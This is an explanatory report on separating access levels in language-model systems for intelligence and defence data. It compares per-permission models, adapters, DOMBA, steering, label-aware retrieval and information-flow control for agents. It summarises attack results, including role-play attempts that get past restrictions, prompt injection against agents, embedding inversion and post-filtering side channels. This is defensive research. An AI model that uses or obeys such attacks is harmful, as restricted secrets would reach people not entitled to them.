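
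Unlike differential privacy, non-interference removes all influence of the forbidden files, however many of them contain the secret, and lets the system repeat the permitted files freely. But it relies on correct labels and doesn't stop a user from combining permitted files into a new secret.

### A separate model for each set of permissions

The simplest way to meet the requirement is to train a separate model for each set of permissions, using only files that people with those permissions are allowed to see. An agency with three classification levels and no compartments needs three models. It doesn't have to test them for leaks between levels, because each user is allowed to see everything their model was trained on.

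Compartments make it expensive to train a separate model for each set of access rights. A person either is or isn't admitted to each compartment, so *n* compartments allow 2ⁿ combinations. Ten compartments allow 1,024, or 3,072 if every combination can occur at all three classification levels. A new report in one compartment belongs in half of the 1,024 training sets, so the agency would have to update 512 models each time it added one.

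The agency needs models only for the combinations of permissions that its staff hold. If 800 officers hold 60 different combinations between them, 60 models are enough. That may be affordable if each one is a small adapter on a shared public model. But an officer who is given a new combination has to wait for another training run.

The agency could instead train one model per compartment and let each officer use one at a time, but each model would learn from much less data. Segal and colleagues tested the effect using ten categories of recipes to represent ten access levels. Models trained on one category had a perplexity of 27.9 on recipes the user was allowed to see, compared with 15.6 for a model trained on everything (lower is better).

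### Modules switched on by access right

A modular design trains one component for each group of files with the same label, then uses only the components that a user's permissions allow. Ten compartments need ten components, plus one for each further label, such as the label on a report that requires access to both PINE and OAK. In *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*, Özgür and Uygun (2024) propose one component for each job role at each NATO level, but they report no experiments. Four roles and five levels, including unclassified, would need 20 components.

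Tiwari and colleagues tested such a design. They froze GPT-2, a model trained on public text, and trained a separate adapter on each group of files. When a user enters text, a router picks the three adapters that best suit the text from those the user is permitted to use. The system runs the model once with each adapter and averages the next-word probabilities, giving most weight to the adapter that has predicted the text best so far.

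Developers usually train a router on all the data, so its choices can reveal something about forbidden files even if it picks only permitted adapters. Tiwari and colleagues instead had the router compare the user's text with a numerical summary of each permitted group's data. They also built a faster version that sorts the groups into clusters in advance, but this seems to break their own rule because the clusters are based on every group's data, including data the user isn't allowed to see. The leak is probably tiny, but an agency that wants an exact guarantee should use the slower router, which adds no noticeable delay even with tens of thousands of groups.

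The researchers treated 50 Reddit forums as restricted groups and tested 500 random sets of permissions. Access to all 50 forums cut perplexity by about 38 per cent compared with the public model, while ordinary fine-tuning on everything cut it by 48 per cent. Access to a single forum cut it by 11.5 per cent, partly because most of the test text came from forums the user had no adapter for. On 79 code repositories, full access cut perplexity by 44 to 62 per cent, depending on the programming language, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it by roughly 75 per cent.

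Answers took at most 1.9 per cent longer, but the system needed three processors at once, each using up to 13 per cent more memory. In the accuracy tests, the router by default read 10,000 tokens before choosing adapters, but in the speed test it read 100. An officer's question may be only 20 tokens long, so the agency should test the router on questions of that length, or let officers name the subject themselves, which worked best in the experiments.

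Some questions need information from several groups at once. *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024), an MIT project with a co-author from the US Space Force, trained a separate adapter on the layout of each of three databases, then asked the system to turn English questions into database queries. Layouts can be sensitive too, since a table's name may reveal that a programme exists. The project's best method runs the model with every permitted adapter and, for each possible next word, keeps the highest score from any adapter.

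The paper measured how much of a generated query someone would have to change to correct it, where 0 is perfect. The combined adapters averaged 0.21, better than the 0.35 of a single model trained on all three databases but on no questions that span them. That model is a weak baseline, because it got at most 1.7 per cent of the spanning questions exactly right. The paper doesn't report how often the combined adapters were exactly right, but their queries still needed changes equal to 20 to 40 per cent of the correct query. A model trained on examples of the spanning questions got at least 98 per cent right. Combining adapters therefore gives up much of what a separate model for each combination of databases could learn.

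*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to serve a user with access to several groups. Averaging the adapters' effects inside the network failed badly beyond two groups because the adapters interfered with one another. Merging adapters in advance was more robust, but answers got worse as more adapters were merged. Training a new adapter on each combination gave the best answers. This again requires up to 2ⁿ adapters for n groups, although Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer combinations.

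These studies suggest that a system should combine the adapters' final predictions and keep their weights and internal activity separate. When Tiwari and colleagues merged weights, the largest reduction in perplexity shrank from 38 to 29 per cent. Combining predictions requires one run of the model for each adapter in use. An agency could therefore train a dedicated adapter for each permission set that many officers share, and combine predictions for everyone else.

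Alabdulkareem and colleagues also note that lower-level files sometimes contain a deliberate cover story, a problem peculiar to secret work. If a Secret file describes a flight as an exercise and a Top Secret file records that it photographed a missile site, an officer cleared for both could get either version from the model. They suggest giving more weight to the more restricted component.

When a model is built from modules, Bell and LaPadula's reading rule applies to each module much as it does to a file. The guarantee then depends on ordinary software that identifies the user, looks up their permissions and loads the right modules. That software must prevent users from altering their permissions and keep text from passing between users' sessions. The shared base model must contain only what every user may see. The machine still holds the most restricted weights, so the agency needs approval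 to connect less-cleared users to it.

Jayaraman and colleagues propose auditing the switching by asking the same questions with two users' permissions and measuring how much better the system answers the user entitled to the data. A small gap suggests a fault, but a large gap doesn't prove that nothing leaks, because a system could answer the unauthorised user badly on average and still reveal one name.

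### DOMBA: keeping to the lower of two probabilities

DOMBA, the method that Segal and colleagues developed, uses all the training files and tries to suppress whatever only some of them contain. It works like this:

1. The builder divides the access levels between two partitions and trains a submodel on each. Levels that share secrets must go into the same partition.
2. For each access level, the builder takes the submodel that hasn't seen that level's files and fine-tunes a copy on them. Users at that level get this copy together with the other submodel, so both submodels know what those users may know.
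3. For each next word, the system combines the two submodels' probabilities with a rule that keeps the result near the lower one.

General English and the user's own files pass through, because both submodels have learned them. Only one submodel should have learned a secret from another level.

The rule doesn't use the probabilities directly. It first divides each one by the submodel's typical probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to every word in its vocabulary. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the resulting relative probabilities of a word, the system combines them by taking either the smaller one or the harmonic mean:

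*f*(*r*₁, *r*₂) = min(*r*₁, *r*₂), or *f*(*r*₁, *r*₂) = 2*r*₁*r*₂ ÷ (*r*₁ + *r*₂)

The harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller number. The system then rescales the results so that all the word probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an officer with no access to the China files asks where a source lives. The submodel trained on those files gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.60, and the other gives it 0.0001. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the submodels agree on how likely all the other words are relative to one another. Those words share the remaining 0.40 in one submodel and 0.9999 in the other. Let *g* be their typical probability if they shared the full 1.0. With a large vocabulary, the figures are approximately:

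| | Submodel that knows the secret | Submodel that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Vienna" | 0.60 | 0.0001 |
| Typical probability of a word | 0.40*g* | *g* |
| Relative probability of "Vienna" | 1.5 ÷ *g* | 0.0001 ÷ *g* |

The harmonic mean is (2 × 1.5 × 0.0001 ÷ 1.5001) ÷ *g*, or about 0.0002 ÷ *g*. The relative probabilities of the other words add up to 1 ÷ *g*, so "Vienna" has a probability of about 0.0002 after rescaling. Taking the smaller number gives 0.0001, the same probability as in the submodel that never saw the secret. A plain average of the two probabilities would give 0.30. The officer would therefore see "Vienna" in about one in 5,000 answers with the harmonic mean or one in 10,000 with the smaller number, compared with almost one in three with the plain average.

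Real submodels also disagree about ordinary words, which loosens the limit. Segal and colleagues proved that a word's relative probability in the combined model can exceed the lower of the submodels' figures by at most a factor that depends on how much the submodels disagree on average. They also proved that no other way of combining them guarantees a smaller factor than taking the minimum. The largest factor they observed was 4.69, compared with 13 billion for a plain average.

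In the DOMBA paper's tests on a small 2018 model, the method lost little quality. Its perplexity, where lower is better, was 16.9 on recipes the user could see, close to the 15.6 of a model trained on everything. On film reviews it scored 42.5, against 41.6 for a model trained on everything and 54.2 for a separate model per film. The median exposure of planted phrases was 2.9 bits on the recipes and 2.4 on the reviews, down from 14.5 and 28.0 with ordinary fine-tuning. But an attack that tried to tell sensitive phrases from harmless substitutes scored 0.54 on the recipes and 0.62 on the reviews, where guessing would score 0.5. The model's answers still depend slightly on forbidden files, so DOMBA doesn't meet the non-interference requirement.

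The protection disappears if the secret occurs in both partitions. If the submodels give "Vienna" 0.60 and 0.55, the combined probability in the same example is at least 0.55. To avoid this, Segal and colleagues draw each access level as a point and join any two that share a secret. DOMBA works only if the points form separate groups with no links between them, and no group is too large. Segal and colleagues expect most organisations to meet this condition but didn't test whether they do.

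An intelligence agency may well be unable to divide its data into two partitions that share no secrets. Its Top Secret assessments draw on Secret cables, and a counter-intelligence file may name sources from every region. That one file could force all the data into one partition and leave the other empty. The builder would also have to find every shared secret before training, including those that appear only in paraphrase. A company with unrelated product lines is a better candidate, but each answer would still require running two models, and the researchers didn't test users with access to several levels.

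### Training or steering a single model

Other designs put all the knowledge in one model and make it behave differently for different users. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, adds a subtle signal to each question based on who is asking, and trains the model to give sensitive information only when the signal indicates an authorised user.

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes a model that uses secret keys and trains on each example twice, once with the right key and the correct answer, and once with no key and a marker that blocks the answer. The paper calls this "access control, not cryptographic secrecy of content". The knowledge remains in the weights, and further fine-tuning might release it, as it released book passages that GPT-4o had learned.

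*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) is closer to a modular design, because a valid key switches on an adapter that can reveal personal details. In tests on emails, court cases and reviews, the models worked about as well as unprotected ones for users with a key, and leaked far fewer personal details to users without one. The key controls which adapter is used but not what that adapter has learned. The paper leaves to future work attacks that probe the router over many turns or try to infer the key from the model's behaviour.

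Activation-based access control changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it produces an answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces recognisably different activations under different permissions. They averaged the activations for each company department to get a reference point, called an anchor. When a user asks a question, the software measures the distance between the current activations and that user's anchor. It lets the model answer if they are close and refuses if they are very far apart. In between, it pulls the activations towards the user's anchor and pushes them away from the anchors of forbidden departments:

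*h*(new) = *h* + α(*c*(user) − *h*) − β Σ (*c*(forbidden) − *h*)

Here *h* stands for the activations and *c* for an anchor, while α and β set the strength of the pull and the push.

The researchers tested three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on invented questions about five departments. Users who pretended to hold another role got round the restrictions about 90 per cent of the time with no controls, and 28 to 31 per cent of the time with written rules in the prompt. Steering reduced the success rate to between 8 and 10 per cent, but made answers 10 to 25 per cent slower. That is a large improvement but still a weak barrier against a persistent insider. If each attempt had an independent 9 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 61 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.91¹⁰).

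*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small adjustment to a model's activations for each permission level. The test prompts contained medical-system documents and questions from staff entitled to only some of the details. Llama 3.1 8B revealed forbidden details in 97 per cent of cases with no controls, 9 per cent with written rules and none with the better version of the method. Qwen2.5 7B still leaked in 2.5 per cent of cases, and Llama's rate rose to 1 per cent when users tried to talk it out of its restrictions.

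Neither team first trained the underlying model on restricted files. In the medical tests, for instance, the forbidden details were in the prompt. The results therefore give little evidence that steering can hide something a model has memorised. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their method may struggle where permissions overlap or where a secret comes from combining several departments' information, and an intelligence agency has to deal with both. They tested only single questions, so a user might extract more restricted information by building up an answer over a long conversation.

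### Whether a model can judge what it may reveal

Single-model designs depend on the model, or monitoring software, detecting when an answer reveals more than the user is cleared to see. Glukhov and colleagues argue that such judgements can't replace access control, because disguised answers and split-up requests get past them just as they get past output filters. They connect the difficulty to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, which shows that no procedure can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. A filter therefore can't always determine what a program written by a model will do.

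One alternative is to give every user, model, tool and file a security level and enforce fixed rules about which of them may instruct, read or change the others. In this scheme, many models start at the lowest level and take on the level of whoever first prompts them.

Supporters of steering have a partial answer to the proofs by Glukhov and colleagues, which cover systems that inspect a model's inputs and outputs. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the proofs don't cover methods based on a model's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues argue that activations change less than wording does when a user rephrases a question, which may explain why steering beat written rules in their tests. But Glukhov and colleagues expect guarantees for methods based on internal activity to be hard to establish, and none of these studies establishes one. Sun and colleagues say their method offers no formal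 guarantee and should strengthen existing access controls rather than replace them.

Sun and colleagues also point to a weakness in access control, which determines what reaches a model but not how the model uses it. A doctor and a billing clerk may both need answers from the same patient's record, but with different details. Splitting records into separately labelled parts is possible but laborious when there are millions of them. Judging content is useful here if occasional mistakes are tolerable.

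The argument from disguise doesn't apply to separate models or properly built modules. If no model or module that answers the officer on the Iraq desk was trained on the China files, the system has no secrets from those files to disguise, even if she asks it to answer in code or rephrase.

### Guarantees and test results compared

Separate models and modules keep users apart by construction, so a reviewer can check the separation by examining the labels, the training records and the code that selects components. The evidence for designs that train or steer a single model comes from tests of its behavior, which the builder must repeat whenever the model changes. DOMBA falls between these approaches because it has a mathematical limit that holds under a demanding condition.

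| Design | What keeps users apart | Answer quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each permission set | Construction: no forbidden file was used in training | Best where questions span several groups | Up to 1,024 models for ten compartments |
| Modules combined at the time of use | Construction, if the router also ignores forbidden data | Below ordinary fine-tuning; weak on questions that span groups | About ten adapters, and several runs of the model per answer |
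| DOMBA | A proved limit on exposure, if no secret is in both partitions | Close to ordinary fine-tuning in small tests | Two runs per answer, and an extra adapter for each level |
| One model trained on roles or keys | Behaviour in tests | Depends on the training | One model, retrained when roles change |
| Activation steering | Behaviour in tests: 8 to 10 per cent of role-play attacks succeeded in one study | Little loss in tests | One model, about 4 to 25 per cent slower |

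An agency should use only the first two designs for the names of human sources. It can still add steering within a compartment, for example to give a logistics officer less detail than an analyst who reads the same reports. The defence ministry might accept steering alone for routine fault records, where an occasional leak would do little harm, but not for Alder's trade secrets.

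## Keeping sensitive material in retrieval instead of the weights

Separate models and modules keep users' access separate, but the agency must retrain whenever it withdraws or corrects a file. With retrieval, the agency avoids this by leaving restricted files out of training and giving the model relevant passages only when a user asks a question. It can then control access to each passage much as it controls access to a file.

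### From a labelled file to a labelled answer

A label-aware retrieval system works like this:

1. It splits each document into pieces, typically a few paragraphs long.
2. It copies the document's label to every piece. A piece can take the markings of its own paragraphs instead, if the agency trusts those markings.
3. An embedding model converts each piece into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises its meaning. Pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system stores them in a vector database.
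4. When a user asks a question, the system looks up the user's current rights and excludes every piece the user may not read.
5. It converts the question into an embedding and finds the closest permitted pieces.
6. It checks the user's rights to those pieces again, then gives them to the model with the question.
7. It gives the answer the combined label of the question, the conversation so far and every piece the model received.

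Özgür and Uygun propose filtering of this kind for NATO documents, using each person's clearance and job roles, but they didn't test it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, finds that permission rules do little to constrain a model once it has the text, which supports the second check in step 6. That check also catches a piece whose label has changed since the system copied it. Step 7 counts every piece supplied to the model, because the model can draw on a passage without citing it.

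Suppose two officers with Top Secret clearances ask which company sold drone engines to a militia. The officer on the Iraq desk isn't admitted to the PINE compartment, but her colleague on the China desk is. The system gives the model the three pieces of text closest to the question.

| Piece | Label | Closeness to the question | Iraq desk | China desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source's report naming the seller | Secret, PINE | 0.91 | Excluded | Supplied |
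| Customs record of the shipment | Secret | 0.84 | Supplied | Supplied |
| Intercepted call about payment | Top Secret | 0.79 | Supplied | Supplied |
| Trade magazine article on the engine | Unclassified | 0.70 | Supplied | Not in the closest three |

The China officer's answer includes the seller's name and is labelled Top Secret, PINE. The Iraq officer's answer covers the shipment and the payment, and is labelled Top Secret. The Iraq officer can't get the seller's name by rephrasing her question, because the name is in neither her prompt nor the model's weights.

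### Why the filter has to come before the search

Some systems search everything and then remove the results that the user isn't allowed to see. In this example, the system would retrieve the source's report, the customs record and the intercepted call, then remove the report. The Iraq officer would get two results instead of three, so she would know that a hidden document closely matched her question. The system could add a replacement, but other clues would remain.

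Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, used such clues to recover hidden data. They ran many related queries and looked for small differences in response times or in the scores of visible results. From PostgreSQL, a widely used database, they reconstructed entire hidden records. From two popular text search systems, they recovered hidden words and, in some cases, approximate passages. They consider filtering after the search fundamentally flawed where users can make flexible queries. They didn't test vector databases, but an agency has little reason to assume those are safer.

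Filtering first makes searching a shared search index less efficient. *Don't Stir the Pot!* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) compares a single shared index with a separate index for each role. If a user may read only 500 of the 10,000 pieces in a shared index, the search has to consider about 20 times as many candidates to find enough permitted ones. If it considers too few, it may miss a relevant record, which in a hospital could change a patient's treatment. Separate indexes avoid this but store shared pieces several times, which took 50 per cent more space in a small example with three roles.

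Han and colleagues propose copying only some pieces, which took 20 per cent more space in the same example. Their method still searches some indexes containing pieces that the user may not read, and they measured its speed but not how much it leaks. For the names of sources, the agency should pay for the extra storage and search only indexes that the user may read in full.

A simpler design gives the model everything and instructs it to withhold what the user is not allowed to see. In medical tests by Sun and colleagues, such instructions reduced leaks from Llama 3.1 8B, but Qwen2.5 7B still leaked in 42.2 per cent of cases.

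### Copies that need the same label

A retrieval system makes many copies of restricted information, and each needs the label of the material it came from.

| Copy | How it could reach the wrong person | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Someone copies the vector database and converts the numbers back into text | Protect the database like the documents |
| Cached answers | The Iraq officer asks the same question as her colleague and gets the stored answer | Reuse an answer only for users who meet its label |
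| Logs | A support engineer reads the prompts, which include the retrieved pieces | Label each entry and restrict access to it |
| Conversation memory | An officer leaves the PINE compartment, but the assistant still has the old conversations | Check the officer's rights at every reuse |
| Feedback | A developer trains the next model on answers that officers rated highly | Treat it as training on the original files |

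Feedback needs the most care because it can put restricted text into the weights, which the agency adopted retrieval to avoid. Memory is easier to control. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that work across many queries, stored items keep their labels, and the system reapplies them whenever the agent reuses an item.

### How much text embeddings reveal

An organisation cannot safely store embeddings with less protection than the documents, because text can be recovered from them even though they look like meaningless numbers. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess repeatedly. In their best setting, they recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly.

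In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried the method on newer commercial embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related prompts and 24.5 per cent of general ones exactly, apart from capitalisation. For Mistral's model, the figures were 31.6 and 18.5 per cent. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

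The health prompts were questions a member of the public might ask, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to recover than clinical notes. A typical retrieval piece is also much longer than 80 characters, so recovering all of it exactly is probably harder. But part of a report can still be useful to a spy if it includes a name.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes newer attack methods that need less preparation. For one of them, the attacker only needs to be able to send text to the same embedding model, and doesn't need stolen texts matched with their embeddings. Running that model on a classified network therefore helps only if outsiders can't download a copy.

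*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that anyone who can read the vector database can in effect read the documents, and notes that early releases of several such databases had no authentication. Encryption helps, but Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *More Than You Expect!* that some encrypted search schemes reveal which records the system retrieves together. An observer could use this to work out the records' subjects without decrypting them.

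### Agents that use tools and write files

An agent can search the web, run programs, save files and send messages, so it can leak a secret through these actions as well as in its answer. Outsiders can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document in the hope that the agent will follow them.

Information-flow tracking addresses both problems by labeling everything the agent handles. Each label lists who may read the item and records whether it came from a trusted source. As with a combined training set, only people who may read every input may read the result.

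Before the agent sends a message, ordinary software checks the recipients against the list of permitted readers and blocks the message if any of them isn't on it. The check doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Labels tend to become stricter with every step an agent takes, which security researchers call label creep. Suppose an officer asks an agent to send a British colleague a summary of helicopter faults. The agent reads a report that both countries may see, then opens a US-only email to find the colleague's address. Everything it writes afterwards is labelled US-only, so it can't send the summary, even if the summary contains nothing from the email.

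*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reduces label creep by dropping inputs the answer didn't need. The system tests whether the answer remains nearly as likely without the more restricted documents. If so, it generates a new answer from the remaining documents and gives it their label. In a test with 14 invented records per question, it found exactly the right sets of necessary documents 86 per cent of the time. On news articles, with a realistic search, the smaller of two Llama 2 models got a less restrictive label in about half of the cases where one was possible.

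If the system misjudges which documents mattered, the new answer may be worse, but the mistake can't add text from a dropped document. A small leak is still possible because the system processes the restricted documents before choosing which to drop, and that choice may reveal whether they mattered.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, a system called FIDES that replaces restricted or untrusted text in the agent's main conversation with a placeholder. The agent can pass the placeholder to a tool without reading the text, or have a separate model with no tools answer a question about it. FIDES can limit that answer to a fixed form such as yes or no, which carries only one bit of information.

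They tested agents based on GPT-4o on a standard set of office tasks. Without label checks, 152 prompt injections succeeded against a basic agent. With the checks, none did, but the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks:

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
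| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Most of the losses came from the rules against untrusted text, not from the secrecy rules. Many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file that the rules treated as untrusted. FIDES also doesn't prevent someone who can see which tools the agent uses from inferring something from its choices. *SPA* reduces this risk by labeling the actions that follow a decision with the label of any data the decision depends on.

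Later systems recover some of the lost usefulness. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent's permissions can only shrink as it reads. Its system therefore lets a temporary copy of the agent read the restricted material and return a short answer in a fixed form. When the system blocks an action, it also suggests permitted remedies, such as getting approval for one particular message. On 20 simulated corporate tasks, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Its success rate fell to 56.5 per cent without the temporary copies and to 35 per cent without the suggested remedies. The lead author works for a vendor, Archestra, and the system's features were likely to help on these tasks. The short answer may still contain a secret, so someone with authority has to decide its label.

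In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) told the agent about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them. This cut the number of human approvals it needed by a factor of up to 1.9. A person can approve an untrusted document once for the rest of the task, but the researchers deliberately required a separate approval for each release of a secret, because whether a secret may leave depends on the situation.

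Files need labels that last beyond one session. If an agent saves a summary of a PINE report as an ordinary text file, another agent might open it next month and treat it as unrestricted. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) introduces a command line for agents that stores a label with each file. It monitors which files and websites a command uses, labels the output accordingly, and holds back any change that breaks the rules until a person decides whether to allow it.

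With GPT-6.2 Sol, agents using Flowsh completed 88.2 per cent of office tasks when a simulated reviewer could approve exceptions, and 58.8 per cent when nobody could. On tasks that combined confidential and untrusted data, the rates were 77.8 and 22.2 per cent. Real reviewers make mistakes, which the simulated one did not. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93 per cent of its coding agent's requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

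Agents using Flowsh completed every task that involved only trusted data, even when the data was confidential. But the rules in that test let an agent send confidential data anywhere as long as nothing untrusted had influenced it. An agency couldn't allow that with classified files, so it should expect more blocked tasks than in this test.

*GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly each input affects an output, so that an input with a trivial influence needn't raise the output's label. That could reduce label creep, but the agency would have to decide how much influence is harmless, and even a small influence might reveal a source's two-word name.

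### Retrieval and fine-tuning compared

The evidence on accuracy is indirect, but it favours retrieval for particular facts and fine-tuning for patterns. In tests by Ramesh and colleagues, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles made a model's claims only slightly more accurate. A retrieval system can give the model the relevant article, but only if the search finds it. For patterns spread over thousands of records, Treutlein and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning than from examples in a prompt. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that access controls commonly make retrieval slower or less accurate.

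Removing a document is much easier with retrieval than with training. The agency deletes the file, its pieces and embeddings, and any cached answers or memories that used it. The next answer can't draw on the file, and nobody has to retrain a model. Answers that users have already saved remain a problem with either method.

Retrieval also leaves a better record for an audit. If the agency discovers that someone mislabelled a report, it can search the logs for every prompt that included a piece of it and list the officers who sent them. With a fine-tuned model, any answer since training might have drawn on the report, and the logs don't show which ones did. Retrieval logs do show what text the model received, but not whether the model used it.

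Retrieval also makes it easier to change suppliers, because the documents, labels and access rules don't depend on the model that writes the answers. The agency can keep its embeddings too if it keeps the same embedding model. A fine-tuned adapter, by contrast, generally works only with the model it was trained for.

The Pentagon had to make such a change in 2026 after its negotiations with Anthropic broke down. Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use them for all lawful purposes, and later designated the company a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers' models and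 that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

Michael said the department was wrong to rely on one model regardless of the dispute, since any supplier's models can fall behind. The models had apparently only read secret data, as The Decoder reported in March, so the department was probably not leaving behind weights trained on its secrets. If it had fine-tuned Anthropic's models on classified files, it would have had to repeat the training and leakage tests for each replacement. The move shows that an agency may have to change suppliers for reasons unrelated to how well a model works. It doesn't prove that retrieval makes the change quick, because staff still have to connect and test the new models.

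### What retrieval leaves unsolved

Retrieval can make it easier to deduce a secret from permitted documents, because the search collects the relevant ones. Suppose a mechanic asks how many helicopters at one base were grounded last month. The system finds 40 unclassified repair records and the model counts the aircraft. The records' combined label is unclassified, but the total may be secret. The defence ministry therefore still needs its list of protected facts, and should test whether the retrieval system can answer questions about them.

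The system also depends on correct labels. If someone marks a PINE report as merely Secret, the Iraq officer can get its exact words. The ministry or agency can correct the label as soon as it notices, but it can't withdraw what she has read. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled documents the strictest label, which is safe but may hide much of an old archive.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) tests whether a language model can replace the person who labels documents. The system should refuse 2,261 of the test's 2,520 access requests, so a labeller that caused every request to be refused would score 89.7 per cent while making the system useless. An agency that buys such a tool should ask separately how often it wrongly grants access and how often it wrongly refuses.

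Retrieval can't supply every skill that training gives, such as recognising a fault from a pattern that no single record describes. The ministry can combine the two methods, using training for skills and retrieval for sensitive material. It could fine-tune a model on Birch's screened fault logs to teach it how mechanics describe faults and what usually causes them. It could keep Alder's failure analyses and, if Cedar agrees, Cedar's test results in separate retrieval libraries.
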